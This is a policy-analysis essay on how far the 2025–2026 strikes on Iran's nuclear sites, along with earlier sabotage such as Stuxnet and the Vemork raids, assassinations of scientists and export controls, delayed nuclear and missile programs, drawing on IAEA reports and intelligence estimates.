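On June 13 Israel destroyed the pilot plant at Natanz and the building that supplied the complex with electricity. The sudden loss of power may have damaged centrifuges spinning in the main plant, even if no bomb reached them. The same day Israel bombed Isfahan, where Iran turned uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. Iran had also built a line there for making uranium metal but had never run it. On June 19 Israel hit an unfinished reactor at Arak that was years from operating. It also killed at least 14 nuclear scientists during the 12-day war.

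Israel had no bomb that could reach the underground enrichment hall at Fordow. On June 21, 2025, the United States dropped 12 of its heaviest bunker busters there. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the agency's board that the vibrations had probably destroyed the centrifuges even if the bombs had not broken into the hall. American forces also struck the underground plant at Natanz and fired cruise missiles at the tunnel entrances at Isfahan, but they did not try to destroy the tunnels themselves. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) cites CNN's account of a classified briefing in which General Dan Caine told senators that the United States had no weapon that could destroy the tunnels. Vice President JD Vance said the goal was to "bury" the uranium.

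There is strong evidence that the strikes heavily damaged the plants. *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (Iran International, 2025) reports an estimate by David Albright's think tank, the Institute for Science and International Security. Drawing on IAEA reports, the Institute estimated that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at those plants. Iran's 126 known cascades, at 160 to 180 machines each, held between 20,000 and 23,000 centrifuges, so the estimate includes nearly every centrifuge Iran was known to have installed. The Institute's conclusion covers only those plants, though, and Iran may have had centrifuges elsewhere.

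The second war began on February 28, 2026, two days after a round of US-Iranian talks in Geneva, and a ceasefire halted it on April 7. American and Israeli forces aimed mainly at conventional military targets, although Israel also struck several nuclear facilities.

### The estimates side by side

Officials began publishing estimates within days of the American strikes. The table lists the main ones. Most of the dates come from Davenport and from Croucher's *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt* (2026).

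| Date | Source | Estimate | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 24, 2025 | US Defense Intelligence Agency (leaked) | "maybe a few months" | setback to the program, with no capability specified |
| June 25, 2025 | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "by many years" | setback to Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons |
| Late June 2025 | Tulsi Gabbard, US Director of National Intelligence | "years" | time to rebuild Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan |
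| June 29, 2025 | Grossi | "matter of months" | time until Iran could enrich uranium again |
| July 2, 2025 | Pentagon | one to two years | setback to the program, with no capability specified |
| Summer 2025 | US intelligence | nine months to a year | time Iran would need to make a bomb |
| May 2026 | US intelligence | unchanged | the same |

President Trump went further than any of them and said the program had gone back decades.

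Gabbard estimated the time to rebuild and Grossi the time to restart some enrichment, so their estimates are compatible. The Defense Intelligence Agency's and the Israeli commission's estimates are harder to reconcile. Officials who described the agency's leaked assessment to CNN said that the uranium stock had survived and that the centrifuges were largely intact. Albright's institute later reached a very different conclusion about the centrifuges, so that reason for the agency's "few months" was probably wrong. The claim that the uranium survived has held up better, and it matters more for a first bomb. Israel's "many years" could be right only if Iran had lost the use of its 60 percent uranium, or if it had no working centrifuges left and no quick way to make more.

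The last estimate is the most useful because it gives figures for both before and after the strikes. Reuters reported it in May 2026, citing three sources, and Israel Hayom's *US intelligence assess Iran's nuclear timeline unchanged despite strikes on key sites* summarised the story. The summary says that before June 2025 Iran needed three to six months to produce enough fissile material, which conflicts with the Arms Control Association's "days". Three to six months makes more sense as the time to a finished weapon, because US intelligence allowed three months or more for assembly, and the summary describes the timeline that way elsewhere.

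Israel Hayom also describes the setback as "up to about a year", which confuses the delay with the time Iran still needed after the strikes. If Iran needed three to six months before the strikes and nine to twelve after them, the delay is six months when the low ends of the ranges are compared with each other and the high ends with each other. Other pairings give a delay as short as three months or as long as nine. Six months is shorter than the Pentagon's one to two years and not far from the leaked "few months", which the administration had rejected.

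All of this applies to a crude device. For a missile warhead, weaponisation would probably still determine when Iran finished, as it did in the 2022 US estimates, so losing the plants may have delayed Iran little or not at all. The killing of scientists could add a delay by slowing weaponisation. The difference between a crude device and a warhead became more important in July 2026, when Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reported that US agencies thought the new supreme leader wanted a warhead for a long-range missile. In March 2025 they had assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

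### Why a second war left the timeline unchanged

US officials told Reuters that the estimate had not changed because the new strikes had not focused on nuclear targets and Iran still had its highly enriched uranium, probably in underground sites that are hard to hit. According to the assessments, the attackers would have to destroy that stock or remove it from Iran to damage the program substantially.

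The critical path explains why the stock matters so much. For a first bomb Iran has to:

1. reach about a tenth of its 60 percent uranium;
2. run enough centrifuges to raise it to 90 percent;
3. turn the product from gas into metal;
4. build the device.

Iran no longer needs the large halls at Natanz and Fordow to build a first weapon, because it had made enough 60 percent enriched uranium for ten bombs before the first attack. Bombing the ruins again would lengthen the rebuilding time but would not delay a first weapon. Destroying nine-tenths of the uranium stockpile would still leave enough for one bomb.

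The strikes destroyed the uranium metal line at Isfahan, but this might not delay a bomb at all, because Iran could prepare another conversion facility while it was recovering and enriching the uranium. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, argued in June 2025 that the location of the uranium hardly mattered, because Iran couldn't make a bomb "without a conversion facility". Conversion is a necessary step, but the IAEA estimates that converting enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb would take only one to three weeks once a facility exists. The Arms Control Association notes that Iran had made small amounts of uranium metal in a laboratory, most recently in 2021, and may still have equipment it could use.

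Nobody has publicly established where the uranium stock is. Albright's institute estimated that 265 to 287 kilograms could be buried at Isfahan, up to 80 kilograms could be at Fordow, and the rest was at Natanz, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). On that estimate, the Isfahan tunnels hold enough for about six bombs. Most of the uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which people could carry out without heavy machinery if they could get into the tunnels. US intelligence reportedly believes people can get in through a narrow opening, although the site is under constant surveillance.

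This surveillance may be delaying Iran in a way that damage assessments would miss. If Iran's leaders expect a strike as soon as a truck leaves the tunnel, they may leave the uranium there even if they could easily reach it. That delay would last only as long as the threat did. In May 2026 the United States was also considering a ground operation to find the uranium and take it out of the country. If it succeeded, it would lengthen Iran's path to a first bomb more than any other reported option.

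The unchanged estimate in May 2026 also suggests that Iran had made little progress since the previous summer. The estimate of nine months to a year starts from the day Iran decides to build a bomb, so it doesn't shrink as time passes. It would shrink if Iran got a small plant working. Either US intelligence saw no sign of that in the ten months after the 2025 strikes, or it could not see what Iran was doing.

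### What the inspectors lost

Iran had given the IAEA routine access to its enrichment program for 23 years. Inspectors made hundreds of visits a year, totaling more than 1,000 person-days, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* They could count the machines at the plants and measure the uranium, even without access to the centrifuge workshops.

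Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law that took effect at the start of July 2025. The law made resumption conditional on guarantees for the security of Iran's nuclear sites and scientists, and on recognition of its right to enrich uranium. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) gives Iran's reasons as security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. At first the suspension was only partial. In a November 2025 statement to the agency's board (IAEA, 2025), Grossi said inspectors had returned to many of the facilities the war had not damaged. They were still kept out of the bombed ones.

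In February 2026, just before the second war, the IAEA told its members that it could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium, or how much uranium Iran had at the bombed sites (AP, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*, 2026). The agency was relying on commercial satellite images. According to the AP story in Newsday, these showed vehicles regularly at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels and activity at Natanz and Fordow, but the agency could not tell what the activity was for.

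Inspectors lost most of the access they had regained when the second war began. By September 2026 Grossi was reporting that they had had virtually no access to Iran's nuclear facilities for six months, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026). In the quarter before the board met in November, they visited only the undamaged power reactor at Bushehr. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained at that meeting that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the uranium stock for a year and a half. This means the agency no longer has an unbroken chain of measurements and seals for the uranium, so it would have to find and measure it again even if Iran reopened every site.

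The IAEA is also trying to locate a new enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. It had planned to inspect the plant on June 13, the day Israel attacked. In its confidential report of November 13, 2026, the agency said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats think the plant is in the same tunnel network that the Americans tried to seal. Iran has not provided its design plans. Two days after the report, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said the agency had failed to name the attacks as the main cause of the disruption, and that cooperation would not improve while the situation lasted.

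### How this widens every estimate

Before the strikes, analysts could calculate Iran's breakout time from measured quantities. They now have to assume most of those quantities, and their estimates vary greatly with the assumptions.

The delay is shortest if Iran moved some of its 60 percent uranium in time and has already installed a few advanced centrifuges at a small hidden site. The Arms Control Association called this the worst case in July 2025 and estimated that breakout would take only weeks. Breakout took days before the war, so the strikes would have delayed a crude bomb by no more than a few weeks. Iran had the means to try this. On June 16, 2025, three days into the war, it told the IAEA that it was taking "special measures" to protect its nuclear material, and it had been making centrifuges faster than it installed them.

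At the other extreme, Iran cannot reach the uranium and has neither spare centrifuges nor the workshops to make them. It would have to start again with less enriched material, and the delay could well run to years, as Israel claimed. The reported opening at Isfahan and Grossi's judgement that Iran kept the industrial capacity to rebuild both count against this. But the constant surveillance also makes the worst case harder for Iran to achieve, at least while the uranium is at Isfahan. The US estimate of nine months to a year is a reasonable middle figure, though it could be wrong by months in either direction, and inspectors would have caught the errors that make the real delay shorter than the estimate.

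The nine-month estimate is probably too long if Iran has moved both centrifuges and part of its uranium stock into Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, because it would then have the material and the machines for a bomb in one place. Iran announced in 2020 that the site would house a plant to assemble several thousand advanced centrifuges a year, and Albright's institute thinks it has room for enrichment as well. The institute's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, written five months after the June 2025 war, found no visible sign of an attack there. *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026) reports that Western intelligence has tracked centrifuges moving in since the autumn of 2025, and *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's secretive facility* (Yeung, 2026) reports that Israel believes part of the uranium stock is there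 too. CSIS has watched the mountain by satellite for six years and, Croucher reports, can neither confirm nor refute that centrifuges are inside.

The loss of inspectors may also have left foreign governments less time to respond than before the strikes, even though Iran needs longer to build a bomb. In early 2025 Iran was three to six months from a bomb, but it would have enriched the uranium at plants that inspectors visited constantly. A year later it was nine to twelve months away, and it could have spent much of that time unobserved. How much less time governments have depends on how good their intelligence is, and Israel's intelligence on Iran was evidently very good in June 2025.

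Outside experts still describe the strikes' effect in general terms. According to Cohen's *The threat from Isfahan* (2026), the Israeli nuclear specialist Ephraim Asculai said in November 2026 that the strikes had delayed the program significantly, but that Iran had the resources to rebuild and Isfahan remained a major threat. CBS News' *U.S. and Israel considering new assault on Iran, sources say* (2026) reported that by late that month Israel wanted another joint operation, but it was unclear whether Trump would agree.

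The halls at Pickaxe Mountain are at least 100 metres down, and the heaviest American bunker buster reportedly penetrates about 60, though Trump had said earlier in November that the United States could deal with the site within an hour. Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, thought that collapsing the entrances would gain time but that Iran would start digging almost at once unless more strikes followed. Croucher quotes a task force of the hawkish Jewish Institute for National Security of America, which defined success there as leaving the site "inoperable and inaccessible". Without inspectors, analysts would have to judge from outside the mountain whether strikes had achieved that.

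## How much time did sabotage and assassination buy?

The United States and Israel were secretly trying to slow Iran's nuclear program long before the air strikes of June 2025. Their best-known attempt was Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. Estimates of the delay range from five years or more to none, and one analyst thinks Iran benefited overall. Outsiders can check these estimates better than those for most sabotage because IAEA inspectors visited Natanz throughout and reported every few months how many centrifuges were running and how much enriched uranium Iran had made.

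### What the inspectors counted at Natanz

Natanz then ran IR-1 centrifuges, copies of a Pakistani machine, in cascades of 164. The IR-1 broke often even without sabotage. Officials close to the IAEA put its failure rate at up to 10 percent a year.

By November 2009 Iran had installed 8,692 centrifuges at Natanz. Within the next three months it removed and replaced about 1,000 of them, or six cascades' worth, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). The trouble was concentrated in one of the plant's three modules, where 12 of the 18 cascades were enriching uranium in June 2009 but only six in November. By the next inspection, staff had disconnected 11 of the 18.

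Those 1,000 machines were about a ninth of the centrifuges installed and a fifth of those enriching uranium at the time. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, incorrectly calls them a fifth of the total. The number of operating centrifuges fell from 4,920 in May 2009 to 3,772 in the late summer of 2010, according to Fox News (2014), although Cato says it rose during the attack. The number was back up to 4,816 by November 5.

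Output moved the other way. Jones (2011), in *The Pleasures of Self-Deception*, calculated the monthly production of 3.5 percent enriched uranium from the inspectors' totals:

| Period | Cascades enriching at the end | Output per month |
|---|---|---|
| February to May 2009 | 30 | 53 kg |
| August to October 2009 | 24 | 57 kg |
| Late November 2009 to January 2010 | 23 | 78 kg |
| May to early August 2010 | 23 | 80 kg |
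| August to October 2010 | 29 | 91 kg |

Other accounts give higher figures, such as a rise from 80 to 120 kilograms a month, because they weigh the uranium as uranium hexafluoride gas, but the trend is the same. Iran was making over 40 percent more enriched uranium with about a fifth fewer cascades, because each centrifuge was producing about 75 percent more than before.

The evidence that Stuxnet broke centrifuges at Natanz is circumstantial but fairly strong. The normal motor speed in its code matched the IR-1's, and the centrifuges broke at well above the usual rate. Albright and colleagues also considered whether a badly made batch had caused the breakage, but that would not explain why the machines ran for so long before failing. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, told Reuters that Stuxnet might be one of many reasons for the delays at Natanz, according to the BBC's *Stuxnet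 'hit' Iran nuclear plans*. In 2012 officials anonymously described the operation to *The New York Times*, which removed most of the doubt about who was behind it.

In mid-November 2010 Iran stopped enriching uranium at Natanz for up to a week. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, thought Stuxnet might be the cause, but Iran could also have been cleaning its computers. Even a full week's halt would have reduced output by only about 20 kilograms of enriched uranium at that autumn's production rate.

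### Why the estimates range from years to nothing

In February 2011 the Institute for Science and International Security, Albright's think tank, concluded that the attack had rattled the Iranians, used up scarce centrifuges and delayed the plant's expansion, according to Dawn. But it said the attack did not "even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium.

Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, argues in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the evidence of damage from Stuxnet is inconclusive and that the attack may have helped Iran. She relies on the IAEA's physical inventories, which show that enrichment performance improved every year, including the year of the attack. Ynetnews quotes her as saying that the worm did not hinder Iran's ability to install more machines. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, found at best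 "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself".

Output rose in all three readings, which differ over whether to compare it with what Iran had been making or with what it could have made. Barzashka concedes that growth might have been faster without the attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* She still calls it evident that there was no setback. But rising output doesn't rule out a delay, because the program could still have been behind where it would have been without the attack.

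Jones's figures allow a rough test. He estimates that Iran needed about 1,900 kilograms of 3.5 percent uranium to produce, with further enrichment, enough weapon-grade material for one bomb. Iran had made about 1,230 kilograms by late November 2009 and reached 1,900 the following August. The date it would have reached that amount without Stuxnet depends on what one assumes about the plant:

| Assumption about Natanz without the attack | Output per month | 1,900 kg reached | Implied effect of the attack |
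|---|---|---|---|
| Output stays at its 2009 rate | 57 kg | November 2010 | none; Iran was 3 months early |
| 30 cascades keep running, each as productive as in 2010 | 100 kg | June 2010 | about 2 months' delay |
| Every installed centrifuge runs, each as productive as in 2010 | 177 kg | March 2010 | nearly 5 months' delay |

The middle row is the most plausible of the three. It includes the improvement in each machine and adds back the six cascades Iran had lost. The last row is generous to the attackers, because thousands of Iran's installed machines were not enriching even before the worst of the breakage, and in early 2011 only about 60 percent of installed machines were. Jones estimates a delay of at most about four months by assuming that output fell in proportion to the number of cascades, by 20 to 23 percent for 18 months, but he notes that output didn't fall at all.

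The attack may also have made the surviving machines less efficient. Between February and August 2010, Iran needed more uranium gas to produce each kilogram of enriched uranium, and Albright and colleagues could not tell whether Stuxnet was responsible. If it was, the delays in the table are too short, but probably not by much.

None of these assumptions gives a delay close to the official American estimate. In 2012 the journalist David Sanger reported that the Obama administration internally put the delay at 18 months to two years, and that some experts inside and outside the government doubted this (account carried in The Irish Times, *Obama 'sped up' Iran cyberattacks*). The estimate isn't tied to a specific capability, but it can't be right for the first bomb's worth of low-enriched uranium, since Iran had that by August 2010. The cybersecurity firm Kaspersky's estimate of "five years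 or more" is even further off.

A delay of that length could have held back a larger plant or better centrifuges. In an interview with WGBH (2012), Sanger said no one will ever know whether Iran would have built far more sophisticated machines if its engineers had not been taking centrifuges offline and its officials had not been firing people while they looked for the fault. Albright and Stricker judged in late 2011 that Iran had largely recovered, but that the attack might have delayed the expansion of Natanz and the arrival of advanced centrifuges (Albright, in *David Albright's Blog*).

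The best evidence for this longer delay is that Iran was short of parts. In January 2011 Albright and Stricker estimated in *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* that Iran had enough material for 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges in all. About 9,000 were in place and 2,000 had already broken, which left 1,000 to 4,000 more. If that was right, Stuxnet had destroyed something Iran could not easily replace. But by late 2013 Iran had installed about 18,000 IR-1s, so either the estimate was too low or Iran had found more material abroad. The United States also thought Iran lacked the high-quality carbon fibre to build advanced centrifuges in large numbers, but Stuxnet did not cause that shortage.

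Official forecasts at the time varied too much to show how much delay sabotage and assassination caused. Meir Dagan, who had just retired as head of Mossad, said in January 2011 that Iran could not have a bomb before 2015, partly because of a series of malfunctions. He then backed away from this, saying Iran could get one sooner in some scenarios. Within weeks, the new head of Israeli military intelligence said Iran could produce bombs within two years. Some American officials spoke of three to five years, although earlier estimates had been a year or less. Jones could not see how a 20 percent fall in the number of running centrifuges could make the wait three to five times longer.

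Part of the answer may be that these officials were counting the time until Iran decided to build a weapon and finished one. By that measure, Stuxnet's effect is even smaller, because US agencies believed Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003. If they were right, losing a few months' production of low-enriched uranium would not have delayed a bomb.

### Did Iran gain from Stuxnet?

Barzashka's claim that Iran gained from the attack depends on two effects that followed the damage. Iran protected its plants more carefully, which made a similar attack harder, and foreign governments believed the program had suffered a major setback, which let Iran make progress quietly. The first effect is likely. In Lindsay and Kello's *A Cyber Disagreement*, Lindsay points out that Iran had neglected inexpensive precautions before the attack, and that once the software became public, Iran got the world's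 security expertise and repairs for free. The second is harder to believe, since the IAEA was publishing the production figures every quarter and Jones was using them to dispute the official account as early as January 2011. Even if Iran gained in both ways, it could still have lost two months.

Lindsay also offers an explanation for the limited damage. The attackers needed the software to stay hidden, and a sudden collapse of the whole hall would have given them away, so they designed it to wear the plant down rather than wreck it. This restraint makes the effect hard to measure, because small losses look like ordinary breakage and a plant built to replace broken machines quickly can absorb many of them.

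Hidden sabotage may also weaken a government's confidence in its own program. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) models a state that faces sanctions or other penalties for pursuing a project and can judge the project's chance of success only from its results. If an enemy secretly makes the project fail more often, the leaders may conclude that their engineers aren't capable and give up. Iran's experience fits the first part of this model. Its centrifuge failure rate rose from a normal 10 percent to perhaps more than 20, its instruments showed nothing wrong, and scientists lost their jobs.

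In the model, sabotage discourages leaders less as soon as they suspect it, because they can then blame failures on the enemy and carry on. In the extreme case, the attacker gains nothing but has to continue the sabotage, since stopping would encourage the target further. Vićić and colleagues illustrate the model with Stuxnet but do not use it to estimate a delay. Iran later negotiated limits on its program, but by then the attack was public and the country had thousands more centrifuges than in 2010.

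The damage from later attacks on Natanz was less well measured. When the plant lost power in April 2021, the first reports said it was unharmed, but Iranian officials later admitted damage to centrifuges, according to The Intercept (2021). Albright thought the attack was meant to break the machines, since power alone is easy to restore. By then Iran had restricted what inspectors could see. Within days of the attack it also began enriching to 60 percent, so any count of broken IR-1s would be a poor measure of the time to a bomb.

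### Heavy water and the German reactor

The Allied attacks on Norwegian heavy water during the Second World War did far more physical damage than Stuxnet, relative to the size of the target. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, slows neutrons in a reactor without absorbing many. This allows a chain reaction in natural uranium, which produces plutonium. The Vemork plant in southern Norway was the only place in the world producing heavy water in quantity.

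The first operation to deny Germany heavy water came shortly before the German invasion of Norway in April 1940. The plant's owner, Norsk Hydro, lent France its whole stock of 185 kilograms for the duration of the war, free of charge, and French agents got it out of the country. About a month after the invasion, the Germans ordered a fivefold increase in production, according to the Norwegian Industrial Workers Museum. The British grew more alarmed in the spring of 1942, after experiments indicated that reactors using heavy water could make plutonium. That July they decided that destroying the stocks and the plant was "of the highest importance", according to a wartime report quoted by The National Archives.

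Their first attempt, in November 1942, failed and cost the lives of all the airborne troops sent. The later attacks did better:

- In February 1943 Norwegian commandos destroyed the cells that concentrated the heavy water, along with about 500 kilograms of it. The Germans had the plant producing again within months.
- In November 1943 American bombers hit the site. They killed about 20 Norwegian civilians and did little damage to the cells, which were in the basement.
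- In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry *Hydro*, which was carrying the remaining heavy water towards Germany. Eighteen people died.

The air raid mattered mainly because the Germans then decided to move the heavy water and its production to Germany, which is why the stock was on the ferry. According to *An Early History of Heavy Water*, they made that decision mostly because they feared further raids would endanger explosives production at Vemork.

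These losses probably delayed the German reactor. The physicists were always short of heavy water. In their last experiment of the war, at Haigerloch in the spring of 1945, they had about 1.5 tonnes and failed to start a self-sustaining chain reaction. They would have needed roughly 50% more heavy water and uranium. But the ferry's drums, which held heavy water diluted to various strengths, contained the equivalent of only about half a tonne of pure heavy water, and German physicists thought a reactor might need five tonnes.

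Historians doubt that sabotage delayed a German bomb. Germany had no industrial effort to enrich uranium on the American scale, and by the summer of 1942 its leaders had decided against a crash program to build a weapon. The remaining work centred on a small amount of natural uranium and the Norwegian heavy water. A working reactor would have been only the first step towards a plutonium bomb, and Germany had not begun to build the large reactors or the reprocessing plant needed for the later steps. The United States, with both under way, took 31 months from its first chain reaction in December 1942 to its first nuclear test. If a German reactor had started up in early 1943 and the later steps had gone at American speed, the bomb would have been ready in the autumn of 1945, several months after Germany surrendered.

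The Germans could have used very pure graphite instead of heavy water, as the Americans did. German physicists considered graphite but dropped it after a misleading measurement. German Army Ordnance chose Norwegian heavy water over other sources because it was cheapest. A government that badly wanted a reactor could have paid for a second supply. In an article on the Allied campaign, Børresen finds flaws in both the nuclear physics and the intelligence behind it. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor work by country, cites the article.

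*The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995) calls the contest a race, but Germany had largely stopped pursuing a bomb before the commandos reached Vemork, so it is hard to find any delay to a weapon that the attacks caused. British planners in 1942 could not have known this. They had good reason to guard against a German bomb, and the attacks may have been worthwhile as a precaution.

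### Killing scientists

Egypt's rocket program of the early 1960s depended on a few dozen foreigners. In July 1962 it test-fired rockets that West German engineers had helped design, and Mossad set out to frighten the engineers away. Heinz Krug, whose Munich company supplied the program, disappeared that September. In November a parcel bomb killed five Egyptians at a rocket factory and another badly injured the secretary of Wolfgang Pilz, the senior German engineer. A gunman shot at the guidance specialist Hans Kleinwächter in February 1963 and missed. The campaign lost its political backing the next month, when Swiss police arrested two agents for threatening another engineer's daughter.

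Israel then relied more on diplomacy, and West Germany helped the engineers find jobs at home. Most had left Egypt by the end of 1965. Egypt never put the rockets into service and later bought Soviet missiles instead.

Besides the bombs, a lack of money and an unsolved guidance problem held the program back. Without guidance, the rockets could not reliably hit even a city. The threats probably made the job offers more attractive, but nobody knows how many months they delayed the rockets, which had no believable completion date to start with. The campaign had an advantage that later ones lacked, because the experts were foreigners who could go home and Egypt could not easily train replacements.

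Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four Iranians connected with the country's nuclear program: Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, Majid Shahriari, Darioush Rezaeinejad and Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan. Iran blamed Israel, which did not comment. A fifth target, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bombing in November 2010 and was running Iran's Atomic Energy Organization a few months later. In November 2020, attackers shot and killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the weapons work that Iran halted in 2003.

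Low-enriched uranium kept accumulating at Natanz during the first series of killings, but this is weak evidence that the killings failed. Only Ahmadi Roshan, who worked on procurement for Natanz, was obviously connected to enrichment. Shahriari and Rezaeinejad are thought to have had skills more relevant to weaponisation, and inspectors have no quarterly figures for weaponisation work.

In February 2021 the *Jewish Chronicle*, a British newspaper, reported from unnamed sources that Iran thought it would need six years to fully replace Fakhrizadeh. It also reported that Israeli analysts believed his death had lengthened the time Iran needed to build a bomb from about three and a half months to two years. American figures do not support this, because the official estimate for weaponisation was still about a year in April 2022, 17 months after the killing, the same as in 2015. An estimate that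 rough could easily hide a delay of two or three months, but it is unlikely to hide one of 20 months.

The killings of June 2025 were on a much larger scale. At least 14 nuclear scientists died, including Abbasi, most of them in the first hours of the war. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, told AP that month that losing the whole group at once had set the program back by "quite a number of years". Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who worked on non-proliferation, told AP that the blueprints would survive and that the next generation of doctoral students could figure things out.

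The disagreement is about where a program's knowledge is kept. Much of it is on paper. Iran kept an archive of its pre-2003 weapons work. Israeli agents stole tens of thousands of pages of it in 2018, but copies probably remain. A program with thousands of staff also has deputies who can take over, as Iraq's did. When the raid on Peenemünde killed the V-2's engine designer, the delay was short because the engine design was largely complete.

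But people who have built and tested components have knowledge they never wrote down, and they pass it on by working beside their successors. If one of them is killed, colleagues can still teach, but killing most of a small group could stop the knowledge being passed on. This is the strongest point in Zarka's favour. Iran's organised weapons work ended in 2003, so the people with first-hand experience of it were already ageing by 2025. The number still alive is not publicly known, so the death toll alone cannot show whether most of the group was killed.

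The only before-and-after estimate for 2025, from US intelligence, implies that the bombing and the killings together delayed a crude bomb by at most nine months. If that is right, the killings cannot have delayed such a bomb by years. They may not have delayed it at all, because Iran can train replacement weapon designers while it recovers the uranium and installs new centrifuges.

For a missile warhead, though, weaponisation probably determines when the weapon is finished, and the loss of Iran's most experienced designers could delay that work well after the centrifuges are running again.

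## Did export controls slow nuclear and missile programs?

Bombing and sabotage destroy equipment that a program already has, while governments use export controls to try to keep a program from getting it. The controls have delayed several programs, but few people have tried to estimate by how much. Estimating the delay is hard partly because some of the slowest programs were also badly run and might have been slow anyway.

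### What a refusal does

When a supplier refuses a sale, the program can usually buy the item elsewhere, but it pays more and waits longer while middlemen arrange the purchase. If no one will sell the item and the program's engineers can't make it, the work that needs it stops. Engineers may also use something inferior that they can make or buy freely, which is partly why Iraq enriched uranium with magnets in the 1980s. A buyer who has to try many countries also leaves evidence of the program. Licensing officials can learn from one unusual order which institute wants a part and roughly how far its work has progressed. None of this delays a weapon if the missing item is for a step that can finish late without holding up the rest of the program.

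As early as 1954, American officials stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling gas centrifuges to Brazil, according to the National Security Archive (2015), a research group that publishes declassified documents. Those machines would have taken many years to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, and Brazil got some centrifuges a few years later anyway.

Two informal groups of supplier states now set most of the rules. One of them, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, first met in 1975 and has 48 member governments (Reitmann 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*). Its guidelines cover nuclear material and equipment, and "dual-use" goods with both civilian and weapons uses. India's 1974 nuclear test had alarmed the suppliers, and so had some of their own sales plans. France was offering reprocessing plants to Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Road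 Ahead for Export Controls*. Developing states regularly complain that the guidelines infringe their right to peaceful nuclear technology (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann 2025, *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*).

The Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in April 1987, is a similar arrangement for missiles and their parts. Its strictest rules apply to rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Membership in both groups is voluntary, and each government decides for itself which export licences to refuse.

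### Can a small team build a centrifuge alone?

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and a former adviser to the US State Department, thinks that controls on centrifuges have stopped working. For *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he examined the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries, along with formerly secret American and British government studies. He told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that he had covered 21 programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He also worked out what a centrifuge requires, which let him judge whether a program had needed foreign help or merely used it, by asking whether a state with ordinary workshops and uncontrolled materials could have built the same machine.

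Thirteen of the 20 states Kemp studied had built enrichment facilities without outside help, and several others could have, according to a summary by Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA (Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*). Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes Kemp's related count of 14 countries that succeeded "using only a minimum of technical and human resources".

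In the late 1950s Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, reproduced the simple Soviet design at the University of Virginia. The US Atomic Energy Commission then paid the Union Carbide Nuclear Company to develop it, to see how easily other countries might do the same. In 1960 the company's analysts knew of nobody who had connected even two centrifuges. According to Kemp's account, summarised by the National Security Archive (2012), a team of no more than 15 people took 15 months to master the machine, make every component in-house and run a working cascade of connected centrifuges.

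The plant such a team could then build would be small. Kemp, quoted in Milan (2025), *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, compares it with the wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, which employed about 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant making enough uranium for one bomb a year would need a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator, and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

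Kemp concludes that technology stopped being a barrier during the 1970s and 1980s. The machine tools needed to make centrifuges were state of the art in the 1950s and are now commonplace, the information is public, and a small plant is hard to detect. He told MIT News there is now "really no way to stop" countries from making centrifuges good enough for weapons.

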